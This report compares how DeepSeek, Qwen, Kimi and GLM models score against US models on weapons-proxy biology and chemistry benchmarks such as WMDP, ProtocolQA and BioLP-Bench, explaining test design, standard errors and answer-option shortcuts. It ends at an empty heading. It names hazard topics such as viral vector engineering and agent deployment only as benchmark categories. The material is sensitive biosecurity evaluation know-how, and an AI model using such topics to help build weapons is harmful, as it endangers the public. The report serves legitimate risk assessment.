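# How DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models score on biology and chemistry knowledge tests, compared with US models

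## The models, the tests and how a gap is measured

Since late 2024, four Chinese developers have regularly released large language models that compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai makes GLM; both are Beijing start-ups. All four publish the weights, or trained parameters, of many of their models, so anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines. Most of the strongest US models run only on their developers' servers.

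Companies, research institutes and government bodies test Chinese and US models on biology and chemistry questions, partly to learn how useful the models are to scientists and partly to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The measured gap between the two groups depends on which releases are compared, what kind of test is used, and how the gap is calculated from the scores.

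### The releases

The table pairs the main Chinese releases with US models that came out at about the same time.

| Chinese model | Release | US models of about that time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1 (December 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | o4-mini (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
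| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | the same |

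The DeepSeek release dates come from the company's own running list (DeepSeek, 2026). The exact dates for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro come from Inc. Russia, a business news site. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, also dates K3 to July and K3.1 Pro to the same Friday. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Alibaba had released Qwen 3.8-Max by November 2026, when Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a new US open-weight model with Qwen 3.8-Max and GLM-5.2.

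DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, whereas DeepSeek-V3 answers almost immediately. Many later models can work either way, and the user or tester picks the mode.

The same model name can refer to different versions or even different models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro as a preview in April 2026 and in finished form on 13 August, so "V4 Pro" covers two versions almost four months apart. When DeepSeek (2026) announced the smaller V4.1-Flash on 10 September, it said that from 14 September it would send every request for V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro arrives. A tester who requests V4 Pro from DeepSeek's servers after that date therefore gets the score of a different model. Testers who run downloaded weights avoid this problem. DeepSeek described its October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, as minor, according to The Straits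 Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

### Four kinds of test

The first kind of test measures recall of knowledge closely related to weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Its biology questions cover topics such as historical bioweapons and viral vector engineering, and its chemistry questions range from procurement to deployment. Evaluators usually use 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, although one version of the paper lists 1,520 and 412.

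In protocol troubleshooting, the model gets a written laboratory procedure that has failed or will fail and must find out why. ProtocolQA, part of the larger biology test LAB-Bench, is multiple choice. One of its questions describes a low yield after a copying step, and the options include changing a primer quantity, changing a drying time, and answering that there is not enough information. In BioLP-Bench, the model must find a planted error and describe it in its own words.

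The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about why a virology experiment failed, often with an image. The questions are meant to test practical know-how that a web search would not turn up.

The fourth kind, graduate-level science, has no special link to weapons. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote in biology, chemistry and physics. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the "Diamond" subset as the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Because the subset includes physics, a GPQA Diamond score only partly measures performance in biology and chemistry.

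### Why evaluators use proxies

The direct way to learn whether a model helps people make a weapon is a human uplift study, in which people attempt a related task, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare how far they get. These studies are slow and expensive, so Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead uses automated tests as stand-ins that show when a closer look is warranted. Benchmarks are also useful for comparing countries because, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they are the only kind of evaluation that gives numbers one can easily compare across laboratories and over time.

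A public test can't contain real weapons instructions either, because it would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of the dangerous knowledge. Two additional experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too hazardous and later tested two small open models on them. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after a procedure that removes hazardous knowledge from a model. This is some evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the private ones, though two models is a small sample.

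Low scores on these tests are easier to interpret than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. Ho and Berg reach much the same view about biological tests in general. Making a pathogen also takes hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, which written tests barely measure. Ho and Berg add that ProtocolQA's makers planted its errors in public protocols, so a real attacker could look up the correct versions.

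They think VCT, though still a proxy, is a much better indicator of real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it tests the practical knowledge a virologist needs, while many WMDP items seem to them like science quiz questions. Even so, a gap between a US and a Chinese model on any of these tests is only a difference in questions answered correctly, and no formula converts it into how much closer someone would come to a weapon.

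### Answer formats and expert baselines

A model that knows nothing still scores about 25% on a four-option test by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60%. This correction is rough, because real models can rule out implausible options and so do better than blind guessing. But it shows that multiple-choice scores understate differences in knowledge between models, since a ten-point gap in scores corresponds to a gap of about thirteen points in knowledge.

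Open-ended tests give the model no options to eliminate, and guessing scores near zero, but the answers need a grader. In BioLP-Bench, a second model grades each answer by comparing it with the original and altered passages of the protocol, so the grader's mistakes affect the score.

Test makers usually report human expert scores for comparison, but the experts and test conditions vary so much that "above expert level" has no fixed meaning. For WMDP biology, the expert baseline is 60.5%, from two specialists who had up to a week and no outside resources. For VCT, it is 22.1%, from virologists who could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-fields. On BioLP-Bench, experts with at least a bachelor's degree and laboratory experience scored 38.4%.

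A low baseline may reflect hard questions, experts working outside their specialty, or flawed questions. Shanghai AI Lab found that even Qwen-2.5-7b, a small model by 2025 standards, beat the WMDP biology baseline by 13 points, which suggests a low baseline more than a strong model. GPQA's expert score of 65% is for the full set of 448 questions. People often compare it with scores on the Diamond subset, but they shouldn't, because that subset keeps only questions that both checkers got right.

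### Percentage points and the size of the test

The simplest statement of a gap is the US score minus the Chinese score. How much weight that difference can bear depends on the number of questions. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question of this type correctly, and the test has *n* questions, the typical chance variation in its score is the standard error:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

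A score of 70% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 108), or about 4.4 percentage points. A score of 87% on WMDP biology's 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A score falls within two standard errors of the model's true level roughly 95% of the time, so a ProtocolQA score of 70% is compatible with a true level anywhere from 61% to 79%.

| Test | Questions | Format | Human experts | Standard error at 70% |
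|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | multiple choice | 60.5% | 1.3 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | multiple choice | none given here | 2.3 points |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | open answer, graded by a model | 38.4% | 1.6 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | multiple choice | 79% | 4.4 points |
| VCT | 322 | text and images | 22.1% | 2.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | multiple choice | 65% (full set) | 3.3 points |

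The standard error of a gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so it is larger than the standard error of either score. On ProtocolQA, a 3.7-point lead is a difference of four questions, and two models scoring near 70% need to be about 12 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The calculation is somewhat too cautious because both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones. Counting the questions that only one model got right would give a more precise comparison, but published tables usually report only totals.

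The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, gives BioLP-Bench scores of 12.5%, plus or minus 2.3 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 25.0%, plus or minus 3.1 points, for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. These are 95% intervals, and the formula above reproduces them to within about a tenth of a point. The gap is 12.5 points, plus or minus 3.9, which is too large to be explained by chance. However, Qwen3-Coder is specialised for programming, and the standard errors do not account for that.

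The formula also doesn't account for how a tester runs a model. Shanghai AI Lab ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B on ProtocolQA with and without their reasoning modes. Reasoning added about 10 points to Claude's score and 17 to Qwen's, which is more than most of the gaps between countries that one would want to measure. Scores from two testers may therefore differ only because they ran the models differently.

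### Odds

Percentage points treat every part of the scale alike, which is misleading near the top. Going from 90% to 96% removes more than half of a model's remaining errors, while going from 50% to 56%, also a six-point gain, removes about an eighth. The odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), capture this difference. They rise from 9 to 24 in the first case, a factor of 2.7, and from 1 to about 1.27 in the second, a factor of 1.3.

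Odds suit tests on which the leading models score high, as they now do on many of these tests, but odds are also fragile at high scores. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 90% against 96% means about 20 errors against 8, and the odds ratio of 2.7 has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.2. A handful of questions with wrong answer keys could account for much of that gap. On a saturated test, where the best models all score just below the ceiling, neither points nor odds can show which of them knows more.

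### Months

The third measure converts a gap in scores into a gap in time. It is the number of months between the Chinese model's release and that of the first US model to reach the same score on the same test. If a Chinese model released in July scores 70%, and the first US model to reach 70% came out that January, the lag is six months. The lag is easy to understand and can be compared across tests with different scales.

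This method dates the crossing only approximately. US models are released at intervals, so the true crossing usually falls between a release that scored lower and a later one that scored higher. Uncertainty in the score also carries over into the date. If US scores on a test rise by two points a month, a standard error of 4.4 points makes the date uncertain by more than two months. If US scores have stopped rising because the test is saturated, a difference of one or two questions can shift the date by half a year.

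A model's lag also depends on which release date is used. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is almost four months longer when counted from its finished version instead of its preview. US government evaluators avoid some of these choices by fitting a statistical model to many tests at once.

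## Multiple-choice tests of weapons-related knowledge

WMDP is the easiest test for comparing Chinese and US models, because the questions are public and a computer can mark the answers. In a side-by-side run of 18 models in July 2025, DeepSeek's best model came within 1.4 percentage points of the best US model in biology and within half a point in chemistry. The evidence suggests that the biology test no longer separated good models from better ones and, more tentatively, that DeepSeek had caught up on chemistry knowledge of this kind.

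### Writing and filtering the questions

For Li and colleagues' test, academics and technical consultants set out the steps someone would take to make and use a weapon, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. In biology, the steps run from choosing an agent, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. In chemistry, they are buying materials, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. The full set, which also covers cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

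Experts flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped them immediately. Two experts checked the rest, and outside lawyers then helped review the set against US export-control rules. For questions about building a pathogen, Li and colleagues kept mostly to knowledge that a low-skilled person could already find online. Large language models train on a lot of this kind of text, so their high scores are less surprising than the test's name suggests.

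The chemistry part also covers more than its name suggests. In the 412-question version, 130 questions cover general knowledge, compared with 78 on synthesis, 65 on deployment and 41 on obtaining materials, so a good share of any chemistry score presumably reflects ordinary chemistry. The biology part leans towards virology. Its largest listed categories are viral vectors, with 345 questions, and pathogens altered to be more dangerous, with 281.

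The human baselines are 43.3% for chemistry and 60.5% for biology, which Shanghai AI Lab credits to a 2025 paper by Dev and colleagues. Each is based on two experts, so one unusually strong or weak expert would move the average a lot. If the chemistry experts guessed blindly whenever they didn't know, 43.3% on a four-option test means they knew only about a quarter of the answers. Few chemists know explosives, nerve agents, procurement and transport security equally well, so the questions probably covered more specialties than two people could. Beating this baseline therefore shows only that a model has broader recall than two specialists.

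### The July 2025 comparison and its limits

Shanghai AI Lab tested the 18 models, all available by 10 July 2025, in Inspect AI, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It used the same settings for all of them, so their scores are much easier to compare than figures from different developers. The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was 0.5. Models without a reasoning mode could write up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. Reasoning models had no limit and ran at high effort where that setting was available. Each model answered each WMDP question once.

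Each score depends partly on luck when a model takes the test only once, because a model that gives two options similar probabilities may pick a different one on another run. The standard error from the previous section covers both this luck and the luck of which questions are on the test.

The choice of models matters more. Eight of the 18 are Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, and none is a Kimi or GLM model. Nine are American, including four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The other five are o4-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, mostly the smaller or cheaper models in their families. The lab did not test OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although all three were available before the cut-off. It ran Claude Sonnet 4 only with reasoning switched off.

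The study tested DeepSeek's best model but only mid-range models from the three US companies, so it can understate DeepSeek's gap to the US frontier. It can overstate the gap for Alibaba, because it tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model instead of the largest one.

The lab adds that it made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, for instance through elaborate prompting. This probably lowered scores for both the Chinese and US models, though it is unclear whether it lowered them equally.

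### The WMDP scores

| Model | Developer's country | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 86.3 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | China | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 83.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 81.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 73.5 | 53.7 |
| o4-mini | US | 87.7 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | US | 85.5 | 69.9 |
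| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 85.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 81.6 | 64.5 |
| Two human experts | | 60.5 | 43.3 |

In biology, DeepSeek-R1 trails o4-mini by 1.4 points, which is about 18 questions out of 1,273. The standard errors are 0.96 points for R1 and 0.92 for o4-mini, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.96² + 0.92²) ≈ 1.3 points

o4-mini's 1.4-point lead over R1 is about one standard error, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points in R1's favour to 4.0 points in o4-mini's, so the difference is not statistically significant. The lead is also slightly overstated, because o4-mini has the highest of several noisy US scores, and the highest of such scores tends to be inflated by chance.

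A question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but the lab published only totals, which put R1 at about 174 wrong answers and o4-mini at about 157. o4-mini's 18-question lead would be statistically reliable only if R1 also missed around 125 (four in five) of the questions o4-mini missed. That much overlap is possible, particularly if many of the shared errors come from faulty questions.

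Qwen3-32B is a clearer case. It trails o4-mini by 4.3 points, about three standard errors, so that gap is probably real.

In chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 scored half a point below Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference of two questions out of 408. It scored 3.6 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chance could easily explain, and 7.1 points above o4-mini, which is a little over two standard errors. DeepSeek-V3 scored 7.3 points above GPT-4o, neither of which has a reasoning step. These last two leads may be due to chance, since the table allows dozens of comparisons and a few will look significant by luck. The chemistry scores don't suggest that DeepSeek was behind the US models in the study. Qwen3-32B was behind, scoring 12.2 points below Gemini, a gap of four standard errors.

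Much of Alibaba's deficit seems to come from its models' smaller size. Larger models can store more facts, and WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B are almost the same size. They score 81.3% and 81.6% in biology, and both score 64.5% in chemistry. Qwen2.5-7B scores 73.5% in biology and 53.7% in chemistry, against 71.6% and 53.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among open-weight models of similar size, Shanghai AI Lab's results show little sign of a national gap.

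Reasoning raised biology scores by only 0.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It raised their chemistry scores by 6.9 and 3.0 points, presumably because a model can work out the answers to some chemistry questions but has to remember facts about viruses.

### Toxicity and chemical safety

The same study included three other sets of questions on hazardous knowledge. Two come from SciKnowEval, a science test set. In one, the model judges whether proteins are toxic (510 questions), and in the other it judges the toxicity of molecules (870 questions). The third is the 675 multiple-choice questions on toxicity and safety in ChemBench, a large chemistry test.

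| Model | Protein toxicity (%) | Molecular toxicity (%) | ChemBench toxicity and safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 88.4 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 66.7 | 58.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.4 | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini | 91.0 | 54.5 | 47.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.7 | 60.3 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.3 | 60.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.2 | 60.7 | 43.7 |

On protein toxicity, R1 is 2.6 points behind o4-mini, with a standard error of about 1.9 on the difference, so chance could explain this lead too. Scores on this test depend largely on whether the model uses reasoning. With reasoning turned on, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B rose from 47.1% to 84.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 72.5% to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3's 66.7% therefore seems to reflect the lack of a reasoning step more than a gap in knowledge, although GPT-4o scored 82.2% without one.

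The molecular toxicity scores don't seem to rank the models reliably. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest score, 62.9%, and o4-mini scores below GPT-4o, which is older and generally weaker.

ChemBench is the most useful of the three tests because no model came close to the maximum score. The best result was 47.7%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off. The test also ranks models within a family in the expected order, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scoring 30.0%, 36.7% and 37.9% from smallest to largest. DeepSeek's R1 trails the best US score by 2.8 points, again about one standard error. Because all the scores are well below the maximum, this small gap is better evidence that DeepSeek had caught up than the same gap on WMDP biology.

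### Answering without the question

A multiple-choice score measures knowledge only if the options don't give the answer away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked this for WMDP biology by asking three open-weight models to pick the right answer from the four options without seeing the question. Random guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%.

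The cues seem to be in the options themselves. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%. One of the published examples asks what an enzyme does when influenza replicates, and the right option is the longest and most detailed of the four. The models may also have seen the test during training, but Llama 3.3 did best of the three, and its training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released.

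All three models got the same 405 questions right in this way, 31.8% of the total. About 14% would be expected if their successes were independent, so they were using the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions to make a "robust" subset of 868. Their own small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 73.3% on the removed questions and 43.2% on the rest.

Assuming that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both answered all 405 easy questions correctly gives a rough estimate of how much this matters for the comparison between countries. Their 18-question difference would then fall entirely on the other 868 questions, and the gap would grow from 1.4 to 2.1 points. With a standard error of about 1.9, it would still be indistinguishable from zero. Under the same assumption, Qwen2.5-7B would fall from 73.5% to about 61%, and it would trail o4-mini by 21 points instead of 14. The shortcuts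 therefore raise weak models' scores most and make the models look closer together than they are. They cannot hide a large difference between o4-mini and R1 unless o4-mini somehow missed many of the easy questions that R1 got right.

The shortcuts also weaken the comparison with human experts. A model that can score 50% from the answer options alone can pass the experts' 60.5% with much less knowledge of biology than that score suggests.

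### Had the gap closed, or had the test run out?

Newer and stronger US models do not score clearly higher than older ones on WMDP biology, so the test no longer measures progress. In the Shanghai run, Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024 scored 85.1%, GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 85.5%, and o4-mini from April 2025 scored 87.7%. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83.0% and its predecessor scored 86.3%. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Amazon's models, with about 82% in biology for both Nova 2.0 Lite and the older Nova 1.0 Pro, and 84% for the larger Nova Premier.

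In the same study, o4-mini scored more than twice as high as R1 on BioLP-Bench and led by eight points on GPQA Diamond. The two models therefore probably differ in ability, and the test on which they tie no longer detects the difference.

It is less clear why scores stall near 87%. Some of the remaining questions may be obscure, and others may have answers that a good expert would dispute. For example, O'Brien and colleagues reproduce a question about why it is hard to distinguish natural epidemics from deliberate attacks in the historical record. The option marked correct is about poor data and secrecy. "Both A and C" is marked wrong, although option C, which concerns the age and bias of the sources, looks like a fair answer too. If a tenth of the questions were like this, the best models would already be close to the highest score they could get from knowledge alone.

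Shanghai AI Lab describes the biology scores as a sign of possible saturation. It also concludes that hazardous biological knowledge is now readily accessible through language models, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. In discussing limitations, the lab notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly, while studies of a range of models found that people using them had no significant advantage over people who had only the internet.

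The lab also calls chemistry saturated, but the evidence for this is weaker. Although every model beat the low human baseline of 43.3%, their scores ranged from 53.2% to 79.4%, so the test still separated them in July 2025. DeepSeek's place at the top is therefore some evidence of stronger chemistry knowledge, and the ChemBench result is consistent with it.

DeepSeek's chemistry scores may still look too strong next to those of US models, because the comparison left out the strongest US models and the reported accuracy does not separate refusals from wrong answers. A cautious model could therefore score lower even when it knows the answer. Refusals might explain why Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.7% in chemistry while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored 72.3%, but the published figures cannot confirm this.

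### Scores published in 2026

Later reports have added newer models, but they test them in different ways.

| Model | Developer's country | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | the same |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | the same |
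| Nova 2.0 Lite | US | 82 | 71 | *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* |
| Nova Premier | US | 84 | 66 | the same |
| GLM-5.3 | China | not given | 78.2 | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 | China | not given | 77.5 | the same |
| Kimi K3 | China | not given | 77.0 | the same |
| Beam | US | not given | 62.4 | the same |

Qwen3-Coder trails gpt-oss-120b by 3.1 points in biology and 7.4 in chemistry. Both gaps are just large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but Qwen3-Coder is a programming model, so its scores are weak evidence of how Alibaba's general models would do. Refusals barely affected these figures. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of biology and 1.7% of chemistry questions, and that the other models refused none. Dropping the refused chemistry questions would raise gpt-oss-120b's score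 by only about one point.

The GLM and Kimi figures come from a different procedure. Reflection AI's software showed each model the question and the four options, then a cue for the answer, and recorded which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. Because the models wrote no text, they could not reason through the question first and had few opportunities to refuse.

On this measure, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of all the models compared, and the lowest score was 58.6%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were close enough to GLM-5.3 to count as tied with it. Beam, Reflection's US open-weight model, scored 15.8 points lower than GLM-5.3, a gap of about five standard errors. This is a real gap in China's favour, but it is only between open-weight models. None of the three reports gives a WMDP score for a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

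GLM-5.3's 78.2% is also only one point above the 77.2% that DeepSeek-V3 scored without reasoning in mid-2025. Perhaps chemistry recall stalled just below 80%, as biology recall did just below 90%. Or perhaps the probability method lowers scores by a few points. In the 2025 run, R1 scored 1.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, and reasoning added 3.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.9 for Qwen3-32B. With a similar gain, GLM-5.3 would score between 80% and 85%, above every chemistry score in either table. Testing this would require running GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the strongest closed US models together with identical settings. Preferably, the test would also extend O'Brien and colleagues' check, which looks for answers that the options give away, to the chemistry questions.

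## Tests of finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols

The two main tests of whether models can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure give opposite results for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini. In July 2025, R1 had the highest score of 18 models on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test. On BioLP-Bench, where the model has to find the error itself, R1 scored less than half as much as o4-mini. R1's lead over o4-mini on ProtocolQA was 13 questions and may be partly luck, but its deficit on BioLP-Bench is far too large to be due to luck.

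### How the tests work

Each ProtocolQA question is based on a published protocol with a step changed or removed, and describes the result a scientist would see after following the faulty version. The model chooses among a few changes to named steps, so it has to judge which would fix the problem but doesn't have to search the protocol for the fault.

BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can tell mistakes that would ruin an experiment from harmless changes. Its maker introduced both into working laboratory protocols. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the 800 cases cover 11 techniques, including copying DNA, infecting cells with a virus and reading DNA sequences.

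Two other parts of LAB-Bench test skills that support this work. Cloning Scenarios has 33 hard multiple-choice problems about molecular cloning, in which a scientist inserts a piece of DNA into a carrier that cells will copy. SeqQA covers 15 routine tasks with DNA and protein sequences, such as planning how to copy a particular stretch of DNA.

Human experts scored 60% on Cloning Scenarios and 79% on SeqQA. On BioLP-Bench, experts scored 38.4%, less than half the expert score on ProtocolQA. Part of that difference may be because BioLP-Bench's maker recruited graduate students as the experts to save money. Beating the expert baseline on BioLP-Bench is therefore less of an achievement than beating it on the other tests.

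### The July 2025 scores

Shanghai AI Lab ran these tests in the same study as its WMDP comparison, with the same mix of strong DeepSeek models and mid-range US ones.

| Model | Developer's country | ProtocolQA (%) | BioLP-Bench (%) | Cloning Scenarios (%) | SeqQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 76.9 | 20.9 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | China | 48.1 | 11.4 | 36.4 | 44.3 |
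| Qwen3-32B | China | 63.0 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 39.9 |
| QwQ-32B | China | 57.4 | 21.6 | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 39.8 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 34.3 |
| o4-mini | US | 64.8 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 73.2 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (no reasoning) | US | 63.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 69.4 | 37.0 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | US | 54.6 | 14.9 | 18.2 | 38.2 |
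| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 45.4 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 31.7 |
| Human experts | | 79.0 | 38.4 | 60.0 | 79.0 |

On ProtocolQA, R1 came within about two percentage points of the experts. It answered 83 of the 108 questions correctly (77%), four more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and eight more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither lead is large enough to show that R1 was better. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, had already scored higher, with 81% on the multiple-choice test in an earlier run by other testers.

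Alibaba's QwQ-32B had the highest score of the Chinese models on BioLP-Bench, at 21.6%. DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower, but close enough to count as tied. R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as either Alibaba model, so the stored knowledge that helped larger models on WMDP chemistry seems to matter less on this test.

Shanghai AI Lab concluded from these results that frontier models now exceed human experts at detecting errors in protocols. Only two of the 18 models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored above the human expert baseline. Every Chinese model scored at least 16 points below it.

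### Why R1 led one test and trailed on the other

Chance can explain some of R1's 12-point lead over o4-mini on ProtocolQA. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.769 × 0.231/108 + 0.648 × 0.352/108) ≈ 6.1 points

so the lead is just under two standard errors. As on WMDP, the result also depends on how many wrong answers the two models share. R1 missed 25 questions and o4-mini missed 38. If they missed at least ten of the same ones, which is barely more than the nine expected from unrelated errors, R1's lead would pass the usual 95% threshold. On the other hand, R1's score is the highest in the study, so luck has probably inflated it a little. R1 was probably better than o4-mini on this test, but by less than 12 points.

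On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini scores 24.2 points higher than R1. The standard error is about 2.3 points, so the gap is more than ten standard errors. Several of the 800 cases may come from the same protocol, which would make the true standard error larger. Even if the test were equivalent to only 100 independent cases, the gap would be almost four standard errors.

A more serious concern is that the scorer, the model that marks BioLP-Bench answers, might give credit to a model that lists several suspicious steps when only one is right, or reject a correct answer in unusual wording. If R1 and o4-mini write their answers in different styles, these errors could move their scores in different directions. The scorer is unlikely to favor US models in general, because GPT-4o scored only 14.9%, below QwQ and Qwen2.5-72B, and the four Llama models scored between 2.3% and 12.0%. Expert biologists would need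 to mark a sample of each model's answers to settle whether grading errors distort the scores.

Answer format probably explains more. OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA that replaces the multiple-choice options with a short written answer. The expert baseline is 54% on this version and 79% on the multiple-choice one. Different experts took the two versions, so the 25-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of format, but it suggests that the options help a lot. They narrow a long protocol to a few candidate changes, which a reasoning model can check one by one.

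With five options per question, correcting for blind guessing lowers R1's score from 76.9% to about 71% and o4-mini's from 64.8% to about 56%. R1 still does much better at choosing between fixes than at finding a fault without hints.

Meta's tests show a similar pattern in a different pair of models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* includes the Meta BioProtocol Proxy, 400 multiple-choice questions about the order of steps in a protocol and about missing steps. Meta's outside experts wrote the underlying protocols for 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b essentially tied on this test, at 51.0% and 50.3%, but gpt-oss-120b scored twice as high as Qwen3-Coder on BioLP-Bench. gpt-oss-120b refused 3–4% of the questions on Meta's proxy tests, and leaving those out would raise its BioProtocol score only to about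 52%.

Meta's pair is not perfectly comparable to R1 and o4-mini, because Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting and Qwen3-Coder has no such setting. But in both studies the Chinese model did as well as the US one when it could choose from a list, and about half as well without one.

The format doesn't explain why o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did so well on BioLP-Bench. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only three months older, scored 28.0%. Something in the newer model's training evidently helped it find errors in long procedures, but the published scores don't show what.

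Over-caution is unlikely to explain o4-mini's weak ProtocolQA result. A model that often picks "not enough information" loses marks, and this habit is visible in the literature and database parts of LAB-Bench. On SuppQA, which asks about details in the supplements of scientific papers, several models scored between 1% and 7%, far worse than guessing, presumably because they declined to guess. But o4-mini had the highest score there, 37.8%, against 31.7% for R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.3%, so it might have lost some marks on ProtocolQA through caution.

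### The effect of reasoning training

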